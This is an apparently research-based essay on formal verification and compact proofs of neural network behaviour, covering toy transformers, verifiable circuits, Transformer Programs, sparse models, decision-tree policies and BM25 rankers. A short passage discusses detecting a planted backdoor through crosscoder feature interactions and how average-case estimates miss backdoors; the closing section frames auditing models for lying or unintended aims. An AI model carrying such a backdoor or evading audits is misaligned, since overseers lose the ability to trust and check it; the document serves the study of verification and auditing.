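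The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the sequence 12, 40, 25, 7, practically all the attention goes to 40, but in 31, 30, 30, 30, the largest number gets only 53 percent. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000. The direct path and the order of the numbers have almost no effect.

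### Assuming the worst

To get a proof, Gross and colleagues replaced whatever the explanation leaves out with the most damaging values possible, instead of averages. They call this pessimal ablation.

Each of their proofs has two parts. One is a mathematical argument, written by people, that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. The other is a record of running that program on one network's weights, and the number of operations in the run serves as the length of the proof. A mistaken interpretation of the network lowers the accuracy that the program guarantees, but it can't make the guarantee false.

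The brute-force program runs the network on every sequence, which takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion.

A much shorter program uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average, which can't be more extreme than the most extreme value in it. To certify the sequence 12, 40, 25, 7 without running it, the program checks sequences with the same largest number and the same last number, in which the remaining places contain only 40s and 12s, or only 40s and 25s. If the network is right on all of these, even with the numbers in the worst order, it is also right on the original sequence. The program therefore never has to consider more than three different numbers at a time.

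A still shorter program avoids going through all the triples. Because the network pays more attention to larger numbers, the program can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume that each does as much damage as the worst of them. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, copying the largest number typically puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead. A smaller number with equal attention could typically push a wrong answer ahead by 43 points. A number one below the largest gets less than a third of the attention but could still do about 13 points of damage, so the program can't verify the sequence. For a number four below, the possible damage is only 0.3 points.

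Gross and colleagues compared 102 programs. These are the averages for six of them over the 151 networks:

| What the program relies on | Operations | Accuracy certified |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it runs every sequence) | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| The three paths are separate, and order hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also, larger numbers get more attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, but bounding related effects separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
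| Also, a simple approximation of the direct path | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| The same approximation, with a cruder limit on its error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The last figure is about 57 sequences out of 16.8 million. The two programs that approximate the direct path aren't noticeably shorter than the third, because they save work only on that path. Nobody found a way to shorten the part about copying, which takes up much of the remaining computation.

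Most of the reduction in operations in this table comes from the mathematics of attention and the finding that order hardly matters, not from the algorithm. Together they cut the count from 2⁴⁷ to 2²⁵, a factor of four million. The mathematics would apply to any network of this design that picks an item from a list. Only the last factor of 16 requires using the head's preference for larger numbers, and that step lowers certified accuracy by 25 points.

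Compact proofs look more worthwhile on longer sequences. For sequences of twenty numbers, brute force would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The second program in the table still certified 88.4 percent accuracy in under two minutes.

These counts leave out the work of finding the proof. The shorter programs need a table of how far below the largest number the others must be, and Gross and colleagues count only what it takes to store and check that table. The obvious way to compute it takes longer than brute force, though they expect it would be easy to speed up. Leaving out this work is a fair way to measure a proof, since proofs are usually harder to find than to check, but anyone asking whether interpretation saves effort would also want to count the researchers' time.

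### When understanding tightens a bound

Across all 102 programs, those that used more understanding of the network gave weaker guarantees. Among programs of the same kind, however, a better explanation gave a stronger guarantee. Gross and colleagues attribute this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Understanding the network better let them write shorter programs, and shorter programs give weaker guarantees.

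The table has one example, the jump from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with the same rounded amount of computation. Suppose two parts of a network both depend on the last number. When it is even, the first part adds 5 to a score and the second subtracts 5, and when it is odd they do the reverse, so the total is always zero. A program that bounds the parts separately must allow for −5 from each, or −10 in total, which can never happen. Someone who knows that the first part depends mostly on the last number can move that dependence into the second part before looking for the worst case, so that the two effects cancel.

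Differences between the 151 networks support the same conclusion. According to the explanation, the attention path follows a single pattern, the size of the number it attends to. On average this pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next one, and the bounds were tighter in networks where this ratio was higher. For the type of program with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the bounds. That is decent evidence for the link, though most of the variation has other causes.

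### How small errors grow

The attention path is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues could split each one into a simple part that they understood and a small leftover. The trouble starts when the leftovers multiply, as in this made-up example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1&-0.1\\0.1&-0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Here the errors cancel completely. But someone who knows only that no entry is larger than 0.1 in absolute value has to allow for up to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 in every position of the product.

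This is harmless for two small matrices. The vectors in the real network have 32 entries, so each entry in a product of four matrices is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms. If every leftover entry is 0.1 in size, an entry in the product can be as large as 3.3. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel and a typical entry is about 0.018. Unless somebody can explain the cancellation, a proof has to use the worst case, which is about 180 times larger.

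In the main network, the leftover can change the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. This is small compared with the change of about 7 in the score when a number increases by one. But calculating the 1.85 limit requires multiplying out the matrices, which a shorter proof is supposed to avoid. Among the methods that avoid the full multiplication, the most careful gave a limit of 5.67, which is still usable, and the crudest gave 2,732, which is several times the difference in score between 0 and 63.

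More interpretability research may not make the proofs shorter. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why small errors don't build up. The errors just happen not to, just as a thousand coin tosses happen to come out near 500 heads. If they are right, a person could understand the algorithm perfectly and still have no short proof.

### Two explanations put to the test

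If unexplained parts loosen a bound, the bound can also be used to compare explanations. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses bounds to compare two teams' incompatible explanations of the same networks. Its main example is the group of all 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives one of 14,400 possible pairs of shuffles and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

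Stander and colleagues had found that each neuron sorts shuffles into families called cosets, for example by where each shuffle puts a particular card. Chughtai and colleagues had found that the neurons work with matrices that represent the shuffles. Wu and colleagues concluded that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly, but that neither had worked out how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

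The following is a simplified version of their account. Give each of the five places in the deck a different number, *v*₁ to *v*₅. For each card and each final place there is one neuron, so there are 25 in all. Take the neuron for the ace and the top of the deck. Suppose the first shuffle puts the ace in place *i*, and the second shuffle moves whatever is in place *j* to the top. The neuron computes

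$$\max(0,\ v_j-v_i)$$

and lowers the score of every answer that puts the ace on top by that amount. If *i* and *j* are the same place, the ace really does end up on top, and the neuron outputs zero.

The right answer therefore never loses any points. A wrong answer's *j*'s are the same five places as the *i*'s in a different order, so *v*ⱼ is larger than *v*ᵢ for at least one card. Every wrong answer therefore loses at least as much as the smallest gap between two of the five numbers. This short argument covers all 14,400 inputs, and a program has to run the idealised network only once to find the size of the lead.

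The trained network only approximates this, so the program also computes a limit on how far the network's scores can stray from the idealised ones. It certifies an input if the lead is larger than that limit. The same reasoning applies to a ranker that stays within *e* of BM25, except that here the program calculates the equivalent of *e*.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and tried proofs based on both the coset account and their own:

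| Proof | Average accuracy certified | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | – |
| New account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The program certified nearly 100 percent for about half of the networks and nothing for most of the rest, so the average of 50.4 percent is misleading. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks where it failed didn't fit the account. In some, the neurons didn't all use the same five numbers, and in others, some of the 25 combinations had no neuron. Excluding networks with either defect raised the average to 91.7 percent.

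This is perhaps the best evidence so far that proofs can expose errors in interpretability claims. The new account might have looked roughly right for all 100 networks in an experiment, but the proofs showed where it failed. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's causal interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results still supported that account.

A certified accuracy of zero is harder to interpret, because brute force showed that the networks were accurate. Wu and colleagues warn that the result is only weak evidence against the coset account, since turning an informal explanation into a program takes judgement and they may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

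### Rectangles under a curve

Neither of these tasks involved a transformer with an MLP, the part that the BM25 account of MiniLM leaves out. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the MLP in the "Pizza" networks, which add modulo 59. Earlier researchers had established that this MLP doubles an angle, but only by running it on every input. They couldn't explain how its 512 neurons do this.

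The answer that Yip and colleagues found is a method from school calculus. To estimate the area under a curve, one can fill it with thin rectangles and add up their areas. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the area they approximate is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\max\big(0,\cos(s+\varphi)\big)\cos(t+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(2s-t)$$

where *s* is half the angle of the correct sum and *t* is the angle of a candidate answer. The right-hand side is largest when *t* = 2*s*, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

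With this formula, they could prove a limit on the MLP's error without running it on every sum, in a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons. For the four clock speeds the network uses, the proved limits on the relative error ranged from 48 to 70 percent, while the actual errors were between 3 and 5 percent. The limits are so loose because the proof assumes that the curve is as steep everywhere as it is at its steepest point. The proof also adds up the sizes of all the errors, although a rectangle that is too high on one side is often too low on the other, so some of the errors cancel.

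A limit of 70 percent is still better than none, and the method clearly improved on a naive bound in most of the other networks Yip and colleagues trained. But the limit applies to the MLP's output, and they did not turn it into a guarantee that the network adds correctly. Checking all 3,481 sums is still the easier way to get that guarantee.

Their analysis also found that the Pizza formula accounts for 86 percent of the variation in the network's scores, while the simpler Clock formula accounts for 98 percent. The Clock formula fits better because each neuron also contains a second, weaker wave that has twice the frequency of the first. This wave strengthens the right answer when the two inputs lie opposite each other on the circle, which is where the plain Pizza algorithm fails. Someone reasoning from the published algorithm would therefore expect a weakness that the network mostly lacks.

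### Proofs that nobody has to write by hand

Each of these proofs required researchers to study one kind of network and then write a program for it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes avoiding this work with a general procedure that would turn any crosscoder into a proof about the network it was trained on. A crosscoder is a second, simpler network trained to rewrite the vectors inside the original network, at many layers, as combinations of a few features from a single list.

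The recipe goes through the network layer by layer. If ε is the limit on the crosscoder's error, then

$$\varepsilon_\ell\ \le\ K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1}+\delta_\ell$$

where *K* is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and δ is the new error that the layer adds. Suppose that *K* is 3 and δ is 0.1 in every layer. The limit is then 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two, 1.3 after three and 4.0 after four. After twelve layers, the depth of MiniLM, it is over 26,000.

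The main experiments used a language model that writes simple stories and has 33 million parameters, about the size of MiniLM. The limits were informative for single MLP layers but, by the paper's own account, vacuous for the whole model. The explicit formula for the interaction error covers only the MLP layers, not attention or the rescaling between layers.

Much of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron. The proof assigns each neuron to its strongest feature and counts the others as error, but in an ordinary crosscoder the strongest feature made up only about 30 percent of the total. Penalising the overlap during training raised this to 60 percent, and the crosscoder reproduced the model almost as well. This is encouraging, but a larger share in each layer doesn't remove the multiplication by *K*.

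The error term may be useful even without a proof. In a model with a planted backdoor, features interacted unusually strongly on the trigger and on some words of the bad response, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the backdoor. An auditor could use such a signal to decide where to look.

However, this line of work has moved away from embedded algorithms. A crosscoder's features represent things like the key objects in a sentence, and nobody has to recognise a known procedure in them. If the recipe eventually works on whole models, it will show that a good description of a network's internals shortens proofs, but not that the description has to be a classical algorithm.

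### Estimates in place of bounds

Gross and colleagues also suggest dealing with errors that multiply by estimating what typically happens instead of proving worst-case bounds. They cite 2022 work by Christiano, Neyman and Xu on the "presumption of independence", which roughly means treating quantities as unrelated until somebody finds a connection between them. In the example with 32-entry vectors, such an estimate would put the typical error at 0.018, compared with a worst-case limit of 3.3.

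Gross and colleagues replaced the leftovers in the attention path with random numbers of similar size, multiplied them out, and repeated this 100 times. The largest difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. In the real network it is 1.85, about four standard deviations higher. So an estimate that treated the leftovers as noise would have been much closer to the real value than the best short bound, 5.67, but it would have been too low, and underestimates are unacceptable in a safety case.

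The likely reason is that the errors left by training aren't random. Gross and colleagues point out that the errors are larger for larger numbers. They suspect this is because a large maximum tends to exceed the second-largest number by more, so a little noise there does less harm. If they are right, the errors had a structure that the explanation left out.

The problem gets worse if an attacker chooses the inputs. An estimate based on ordinary pages would put the effect of the toy ranker's unexplained neuron near zero, which would not help against keyword stuffing. Such an estimate would also put a backdoor's effect near zero, since a backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger.

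Heuristic estimates also compete with random sampling, which takes little compute and needs no interpretation. Gross and colleagues used sampling to estimate the true accuracy on twenty-number sequences, where brute force was infeasible. Estimates based on the network's internals would be most valuable for failures too rare to turn up in a sample, but those estimates are also the hardest to check.

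### How far toy tasks can take the argument

For finding a maximum, composing permutations and modular addition, the specification is one line long and nobody disputes it. In the basic versions, researchers can also test every input and compare what they proved with the network's actual behavior. A ranker has neither advantage. The closest equivalent would be a proof that the ranker obeys one of the retrieval axioms for at least a given share of documents, but a ranker could obey the axiom for most documents and still rank badly.

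The most effective shortcut might not work for MiniLM either. Gross and colleagues could replace mixtures of numbers with simpler sequences because their network has one layer, whose head averages vectors that don't depend on each other. In MiniLM, every layer after the first works on vectors that already reflect the rest of the text, and the MLPs transform them in between. The vector for "Wellesley" differs between a query about colleges and one about islands, so the program can't check the words separately and then average the results.

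Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly as a way of judging explanations, but they say it is an open problem how to scale the method to much larger models and keep the bounds informative. Jaburi also worked on the card-shuffling proofs, and Gross co-wrote all four studies, so the results have had few outside tests. The studies mostly measured their savings against brute force. A fairer comparison would be with a conventional verifier that bounds many inputs at once without using the algorithm, but nobody seems to have run one on the same networks.

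## Is it easier to build the algorithm in than to find it afterwards?

Every proof about an unmodified network has to allow for whatever the algorithm doesn't explain. An engineer can instead change the network until the algorithm explains all or nearly all of it. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) did this by installing a short program in a language model the size of GPT-2 Small, then proved that the part containing the program closes quotation marks correctly on 1,280 prompts.

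### Four properties of a circuit

Each prompt contains an opening quotation mark, single or double, and the model has to close it with the same kind. Somani compares only the model's scores for these two marks. To isolate a circuit, Somani sets every connection outside it to zero. A short reference program gives the correct mark.

| Property | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Agreement | On every listed prompt, the circuit picks the same mark as the reference program |
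| Necessity | For each connection, deleting it changes the circuit's answer on at least one prompt |
| Invariance | Prompts that differ only in irrelevant content get the same answer |
| Robustness | The answer stays the same if every number in the circuit's final vector shifts by up to ε |

If the reference program ignores the irrelevant content, a circuit that always agrees with it must ignore that content too, so agreement implies invariance. Somani acknowledges that anyone could also check agreement by running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts.

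Robustness does need a proof, because there are infinitely many ways to shift a vector. The proof is short. Each mark's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final vector, so the right mark keeps its lead if

$$\text{lead}>\varepsilon\sum_i|u_i-v_i|$$

where *u* and *v* are the weights for the right and the wrong mark. If the lead is 2 and the sum is 100, the answer is safe for any ε below 0.02. The shifts are changes to an internal vector, though, so the result doesn't tell us what happens when someone changes a word in the prompt.

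### Removing what a solver can't handle

A solver is a program that either proves a logical formula or finds a counterexample. Solvers handle sums and comparisons well but handle division, square roots and products of two unknowns badly, and an ordinary transformer contains all three of these harder operations.

The division and the square roots come from normalisation, the rescaling step that the formula for the residual stream left out. It divides each vector by its standard deviation, which varies between inputs. Somani's model normalised in 25 places. During 5,000 further training steps, Somani replaced each standard deviation with a fixed number, then merged the resulting multiplications into the neighbouring weights. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 0.0087. Two earlier changes, to the neurons and to the way attention weights are scaled, had raised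 it more. Altogether the loss rose from 3.134 for a standard model to 3.206.

A tiny model with about 8,000 parameters shows why removing normalisation was worthwhile. Somani first replaced normalisation with something a solver can handle in pieces. In one retrained copy, the robustness check was inconclusive for half of the inputs, even for very small shifts, although no wrong answer turned up. A copy without normalisation passed the check.

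The products of unknowns come mainly from the way attention heads compare tokens. Somani's program heads replace this comparison with a fixed rule about which tokens occur and where, such as "attend to the last quotation mark". Trained weights still determine what the head copies from that position.

### Circuits that were almost exact

Before building anything, Somani looked for circuits in the unmodified model, choosing each circuit on one set of prompts and testing it once on fresh ones. In a similar task, the model has to close a square or curly bracket. The first bracket circuit was perfect on the 256 prompts used to choose it but got only 247 of 256 fresh ones right. After a search on more prompts, a new circuit got 255 of 256. The last one got all 512 right, but only by keeping all 144 attention heads, so the search had hardly narrowed down which parts of the model were needed.

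Quotation marks were easier than brackets. A circuit with 17 connections missed one fresh prompt in 512, and the final version, with a program installed, needed only three connections. Both tasks amount to finding the opening symbol and copying its type, so Somani attributes the difference to how training spread the two behaviours over the network. That is plausible, but comparing the three connections for quotation marks with the 144 heads for brackets isn't fair, because Somani hasn't yet tried to install a program for brackets. Among the circuits found by searching, the one for quotation marks had 17 connections and made one mistake, while the one for brackets had 340 and made none.

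### The model that bypassed its program

Somani built the quotation circuit by replacing two heads, 7.11 and 9.0, with programs and retraining the whole model to recover its performance. Two attempts of 10,000 steps each still left some prompts wrong, but a longer one got them all right. When Somani deleted both programs, however, none of the answers changed, so the model was closing quotation marks without them.

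In the tiny model too, ordinary retraining had restored the behaviour but left the program unused. Somani then trained the model to fail when a program was missing. This made the model depend on each program, but part of the task moved to another head. The programs performed the task only after Somani had replaced that head as well.

In the larger model, a backup route already handled most prompts before retraining. When Somani deleted the two original heads from the version without any programs, it still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right, or 98 percent. Retraining extended the backup route to the other 24. Deleting the whole circuit that the search had selected left 710 right answers, not far above the 640 expected from guessing.

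This is a serious problem for any claim that an algorithm is "in" a network. An algorithm can give perfect answers when everything else is removed, yet have no influence on what the whole network does. A proof about it would then be true but useless, because any failure would come from the route the network does use. Only deleting the algorithm reveals the problem. The BM25 account of MiniLM does fairly well on this test, because ablating the thirteen matching heads nearly erased the difference between exact and related matches.

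Somani's remedy was to train only the program heads and freeze every other parameter, recording digital fingerprints of the frozen values so that others can confirm they didn't change. With the programs deleted, the model is exactly the same before and after this training, so the training can't have built a new bypass. Adjusting just two numbers, the strength of each program head's output, was enough to get all 1,280 prompts right. For the final version, Somani also retrained the heads' input and output weights, which made the model slightly better at predicting text.

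The old backup route is still there. Without its programs, the finished model answers 1,256 prompts correctly, as before.

### What the proof covers

The final circuit runs from the embedding to the first MLP, then to program head 7.11, then to the scores. Head 9.0 turned out to be unnecessary. The circuit has all four properties on all 1,280 prompts, and the full check took 67 seconds. Deleting any one of the three connections makes the circuit wrong on all 640 prompts with one of the two kinds of mark. The proof of robustness used an ε of 0.01, and robustness holds for shifts of 0.015 even on the most fragile prompt.

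So the verification covers one part of a modified model, on a fixed list of prompts. Somani is careful to make no claim about the original model, other prompts or brackets at this scale. The list includes the prompts used to choose and adjust the programs, and a solver found an input outside the list on which the circuit fails.

The proof also treats the circuit in isolation, but in the running model the other components add to the same scores. Somani ran the complete model on every prompt and got 1,280 right answers, but that is a test, not a proof, and 1,256 of those answers didn't depend on the program. The proof therefore adds little to the test as a guarantee about quotation marks. The more useful contribution is the method of restricting training so that it can't undo the structure a proof relies on.

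All the changes together raised the model's perplexity by about 11 percent, from about 23.0 to 25.6. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so higher is worse.

### Transformers that convert to Python

A more thorough approach restricts the whole network from the start. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) designed transformers that convert automatically into Python code. Each attention head reads named variables, follows a simple matching rule and writes its result to a new variable. Each MLP is a lookup table. The network may blend several rules during training, but training gradually reduces the blend to one. The final code gives the same outputs as the final network.

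On short inputs, these networks were more than 99 percent accurate on five of seven small tasks, such as sorting and reversing a list. Standard transformers did better on most tasks, and in the hardest setting, with longer inputs and more symbols, the gap was over 50 percentage points. But the best Transformer Program did better than a small standard transformer at finding names of people, places and organisations in news sentences of up to 32 words, scoring 76.1 out of 100 compared with 70.5.

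Readable code doesn't have to contain a recognisable algorithm. A person can write a sorting program for a transformer with two layers and one attention head. The learned sorting program that Friedman and colleagues examined had about 300 lines and relied on rules of thumb. For example, one head looked for a 1 when filling early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones. The design constraints made the program readable, but training still produced whatever worked on the data.

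Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) tested such programs more strictly in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*. One task was to replace each symbol in a list with the number of times it occurs. A trained program got every sampled test right, but answered "six" when given seven copies of the symbol 4. Its code counted to seven correctly, but no training example had needed the answer "seven", so the program had no such label to output.

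This task is small enough to check completely, with only 335,922 possible lists of one to seven symbols drawn from six. Another trained network, also perfect on its sampled test, was wrong on 42 of them. A random sample of 2,000 lists would miss all 42 more than three quarters of the time. Reading the code helped to show what was wrong. After Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts, five retrained networks were right on every list, which fully verifies them on this small domain.

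The proof came from brute force. On a related task, a solver took about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven, counting the start marker, and hadn't finished length eight after eight hours. Lee and colleagues then ran the program on every input of that length. Even with readable code, reasoning about all inputs at once took longer than testing each one.

Harder tasks also produced code that people can barely follow. For ranking symbols by how often they occur, the programs had over 2,000 lines, and the best got only 58 percent of complete answers right. Forcing a network to use single rules can also reduce accuracy. One network for addition got 90.5 percent of complete answers right while it could still blend rules, but the program extracted from it at that point got 14.2 percent right.

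A proof for inputs of *every* length requires a simpler programming language. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses one built around counting. For example, a program for balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets up to each point in a text, and accepts the text if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the final counts are equal. Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into a form that existing checkers can handle, and can prove that two programs agree on texts of any length. For 15 of 18 test languages, they found a compact program and proved it equivalent to a reference program within five minutes. The general problem is undecidable, so no checker can settle every case.

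Jiang and colleagues find these programs with a random search that makes small edits and mostly keeps the ones that help, so the programs were never neural networks. Theory connects the language they are written in to what transformers can learn, but a proof about one of these programs covers a particular transformer only if someone also proves that the two agree.

### Networks with most weights removed

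In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI study, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) let training determine the algorithm but restrict the network to very few connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remains.

They trained these models on Python code and studied 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it with the rest of the network fixed at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In the quotation circuit, one neuron detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head finds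 the mark and copies its type. Somani's three-connection circuit has the same overall structure.

The circuit for nested lists led to a correct prediction. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply it is nested. One head measures the depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, the same as one among 20. A long nested list should therefore look like a flat one, and when Gao and colleagues tried long lists, the model did close them wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This was a harder test than any the BM25 account has faced, because the circuit was used to predict a failure nobody had looked for.

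None of this is a proof. Gao and colleagues rely on deletion experiments, which they call an imperfect measure of faithfulness, and they interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. Somani took two circuits derived from this work and used a solver to check short programs proposed as explanations of them. The program for quotation marks matched every example used to fit it, but the solver found a three-token counterexample, a quotation mark between two exclamation marks. The bracket program passed the check on its whole domain, a small set of simplified inputs.

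Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect sparse models to ever match the best ordinary ones. But more of each model may be readable than these few circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

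### Replacing the network with a decision tree

In control problems, engineers can sometimes train a network, copy its behaviour into something simpler and discard the network. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, did this with decision trees, which choose an action through a series of tests, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle. The tree learns from the network's choices in the situations the tree itself gets into. Situations where a wrong action would badly hurt performance count for more, which made the trees about ten times smaller than those from an earlier method.

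In a simplified version of the video game Pong, a decision tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 trial games, but a solver found a way for it to lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs, adding one question to the tree or making the paddle slightly longer, and for each they proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses. The original network did not fail in that situation, so copying the network into a tree had introduced the error, but nobody could tell whether the network had other weaknesses.

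Another test measured how far a situation can change before the controller picks a different action. For a 769-node decision tree that played the real Atari game perfectly, this took under three seconds per situation. For a neural controller, a verifier took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of five situations and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

The trees lost little or nothing in performance. On the harder task of making a simulated two-legged cheetah run, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned 4 percent less reward than the network, but Bastani and colleagues report no proof about that tree. All these controllers work from short lists of measurements, such as the position and speed of a ball. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary code. It translates controllers written in Python into formulas for a solver, which proves that they follow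 safety rules for all valid inputs. Ordinary tests check for other problems, such as crashes.

This approach leaves no unexplained remainder because people use the surrogate tree instead of the network. The tree doesn't have to match the network closely, as long as it performs well enough.

### Rankers designed around matching words

Search engineers have tried to build term matching into neural rankers instead of finding it there afterwards. Boytsov and Kolter (2021), in *Exploring Classic and Neural Lexical Translation Models for Information Retrieval*, revived a formula from machine translation:

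$$s(q,d)=\prod_{t\in q}\ \frac{1}{|d|}\sum_{w\in d}T(t\mid w)$$

*T*(*t*|*w*) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the document word *w* supports the query word *t*. Suppose the query is "Quebec" and a document has four words, with *T* equal to 0.6 for "Quebec", 0.2 for "Canada" and 0 for the other two. The document's score is the average, 0.8/4 = 0.2. If a second "Quebec" replaces "Canada", the score rises to 0.3.

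In the simpler version, a small network computes *T* once for each pair of words, and the results go into a fixed table. This makes it possible to prove that, for a one-word query such as "Quebec", replacing any other word with "Quebec" can't lower the score, provided that no word supports "Quebec" more than "Quebec" itself does. Anyone can check that condition by reading one column of the table. Engineers can also guarantee it in advance, because the design gives an exact match a fixed value *p* and multiplies all other values by 1 − *p*. If *p* is at least one half, no related word can count for more than an exact match, whatever the network has learned. With several query words the rule is weaker, because the replaced word may have supported another query word.

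The other version applies the same formula to BERT's output, so *T* depends on each word's context. Changing one word can then change every value in the sum, so the proof no longer works. Boytsov and Kolter compared both versions with BM25 and an ordinary BERT ranker on passages from MS MARCO. They used the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 point if the relevant passage comes first, a half if second, a third if third, and so on.

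| Ranker | Mean reciprocal rank | Time to score 1,000 passages |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.256 | 0.5 milliseconds |
| BM25 plus the fixed table | 0.298 | 2.4 milliseconds |
| The formula on top of BERT | 0.426 | 16 seconds |
| Ordinary BERT ranker | 0.426 | 15 seconds |

The fixed table provides only a quarter of BERT's improvement over BM25. The formula on top of BERT provides all of it and makes it easy to see which pairs of words contributed most to a score, but BERT computes the formula's inputs, and nobody can verify that computation. The surrogate for MiniLM has the same weakness, since its inputs also come from the network.

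Other rankers built around term matching face the same trade-off. DRMM, from 2016, sorts the similarities between a query word and the words of a document into bins, and a small network turns the bins into a score. A version that also uses BERT's vectors scored 0.425 in the same comparison. SPLADE, from 2021, uses BERT to weight words in the vocabulary, including related words that the text doesn't contain. It then multiplies each word's weight in the query by its weight in the document and adds the products. This last step is as simple as BM25, but a proof about how an edit changes the score would still have to cover BERT.

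### What each design gives up

| Design | What people can check | What it costs | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program head in a language model | Four properties of one circuit on listed prompts | Perplexity about 11% higher | One task, in a model the size of GPT-2 Small |
| Transformer Programs | Every input, if the inputs are short | Over 50 points of accuracy in the hardest setting | Complete checks on lists of up to seven symbols |
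| Counting programs | Agreement with a reference program at any length | Some simple tasks, such as telling odd counts from even, are out of reach | Small artificial languages |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Small circuits, by experiment only | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Decision trees | Whether a controller can ever fail | From nothing to 4% of the reward | Proofs for simple games and a balancing task |
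| BM25 plus a fixed word table | How the score responds to a repeated query word | Three quarters of BERT's gain over BM25 | A collection of 8.8 million passages |

Building the algorithm in makes proofs easier, most clearly where a simple program can do the whole job. The best example is Pong, where decision trees played as well as the networks they replaced, so there was no reason to keep the networks. In ranking, however, the simple formula performs much worse than the network.

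### Using BM25 alone

BM25 by itself is the easiest ranker to verify. One can prove in a few lines of algebra how it treats repeated and rare words, and anyone can recompute a document's score by hand. It is also about 30,000 times as fast as BERT in Boytsov and Kolter's comparison. BM25 may be enough for a collection where users know the exact terms. MiniLM ranked one medical collection slightly worse than BM25 did, so it makes sense to measure the gain from a neural ranker on one's own documents before accepting a ranker that nobody can verify.

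On ordinary web searches the loss is large. Besides the gap in the table, BM25 scored 0.522 on nDCG@10, against BERT's 0.686, on a smaller set of queries with more careful relevance judgements. The provable properties don't make up for this, because none of them guarantees that a page answers the question. BM25 provably gives no credit to a page that uses only synonyms of the query words, even though that page may be the best one.

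A compromise is to keep BM25 as the main score and limit how much a network can change it:

$$s(d)=\mathrm{BM25}(d)+\text{a neural correction between }-e\text{ and }+e$$

The engineer then chooses the bound *e*, which nobody can calculate for MiniLM. If *e* is 1, the earlier guarantees for the query "Wellesley college" hold whatever the network does. Boytsov and Kolter already add a neural score to BM25, so the only new step would be to cap that score. A tighter cap would give stronger guarantees but remove more of the network's benefit. They didn't test a cap, so it is unclear whether any setting keeps enough of both.

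## What can auditors of larger models take from this?

The networks with proofs are tiny or heavily restricted, and in each case the requirement can be stated in one line. Commercial language models accept any text, and their auditors want to know whether a model will lie, help with an attack or pursue an aim its developer never intended, none of which anyone has defined exactly.

### How much of a large model anyone can trace

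Circuit tracing is a prominent method for following a language model's steps. *Circuit Tracing* describes how investigators train simpler components to approximate the model's MLPs, swap them in, and trace the computation in this "replacement model" for one prompt at a time. They are therefore tracing a surrogate, and part of the surrogate's own computation remains unexplained.

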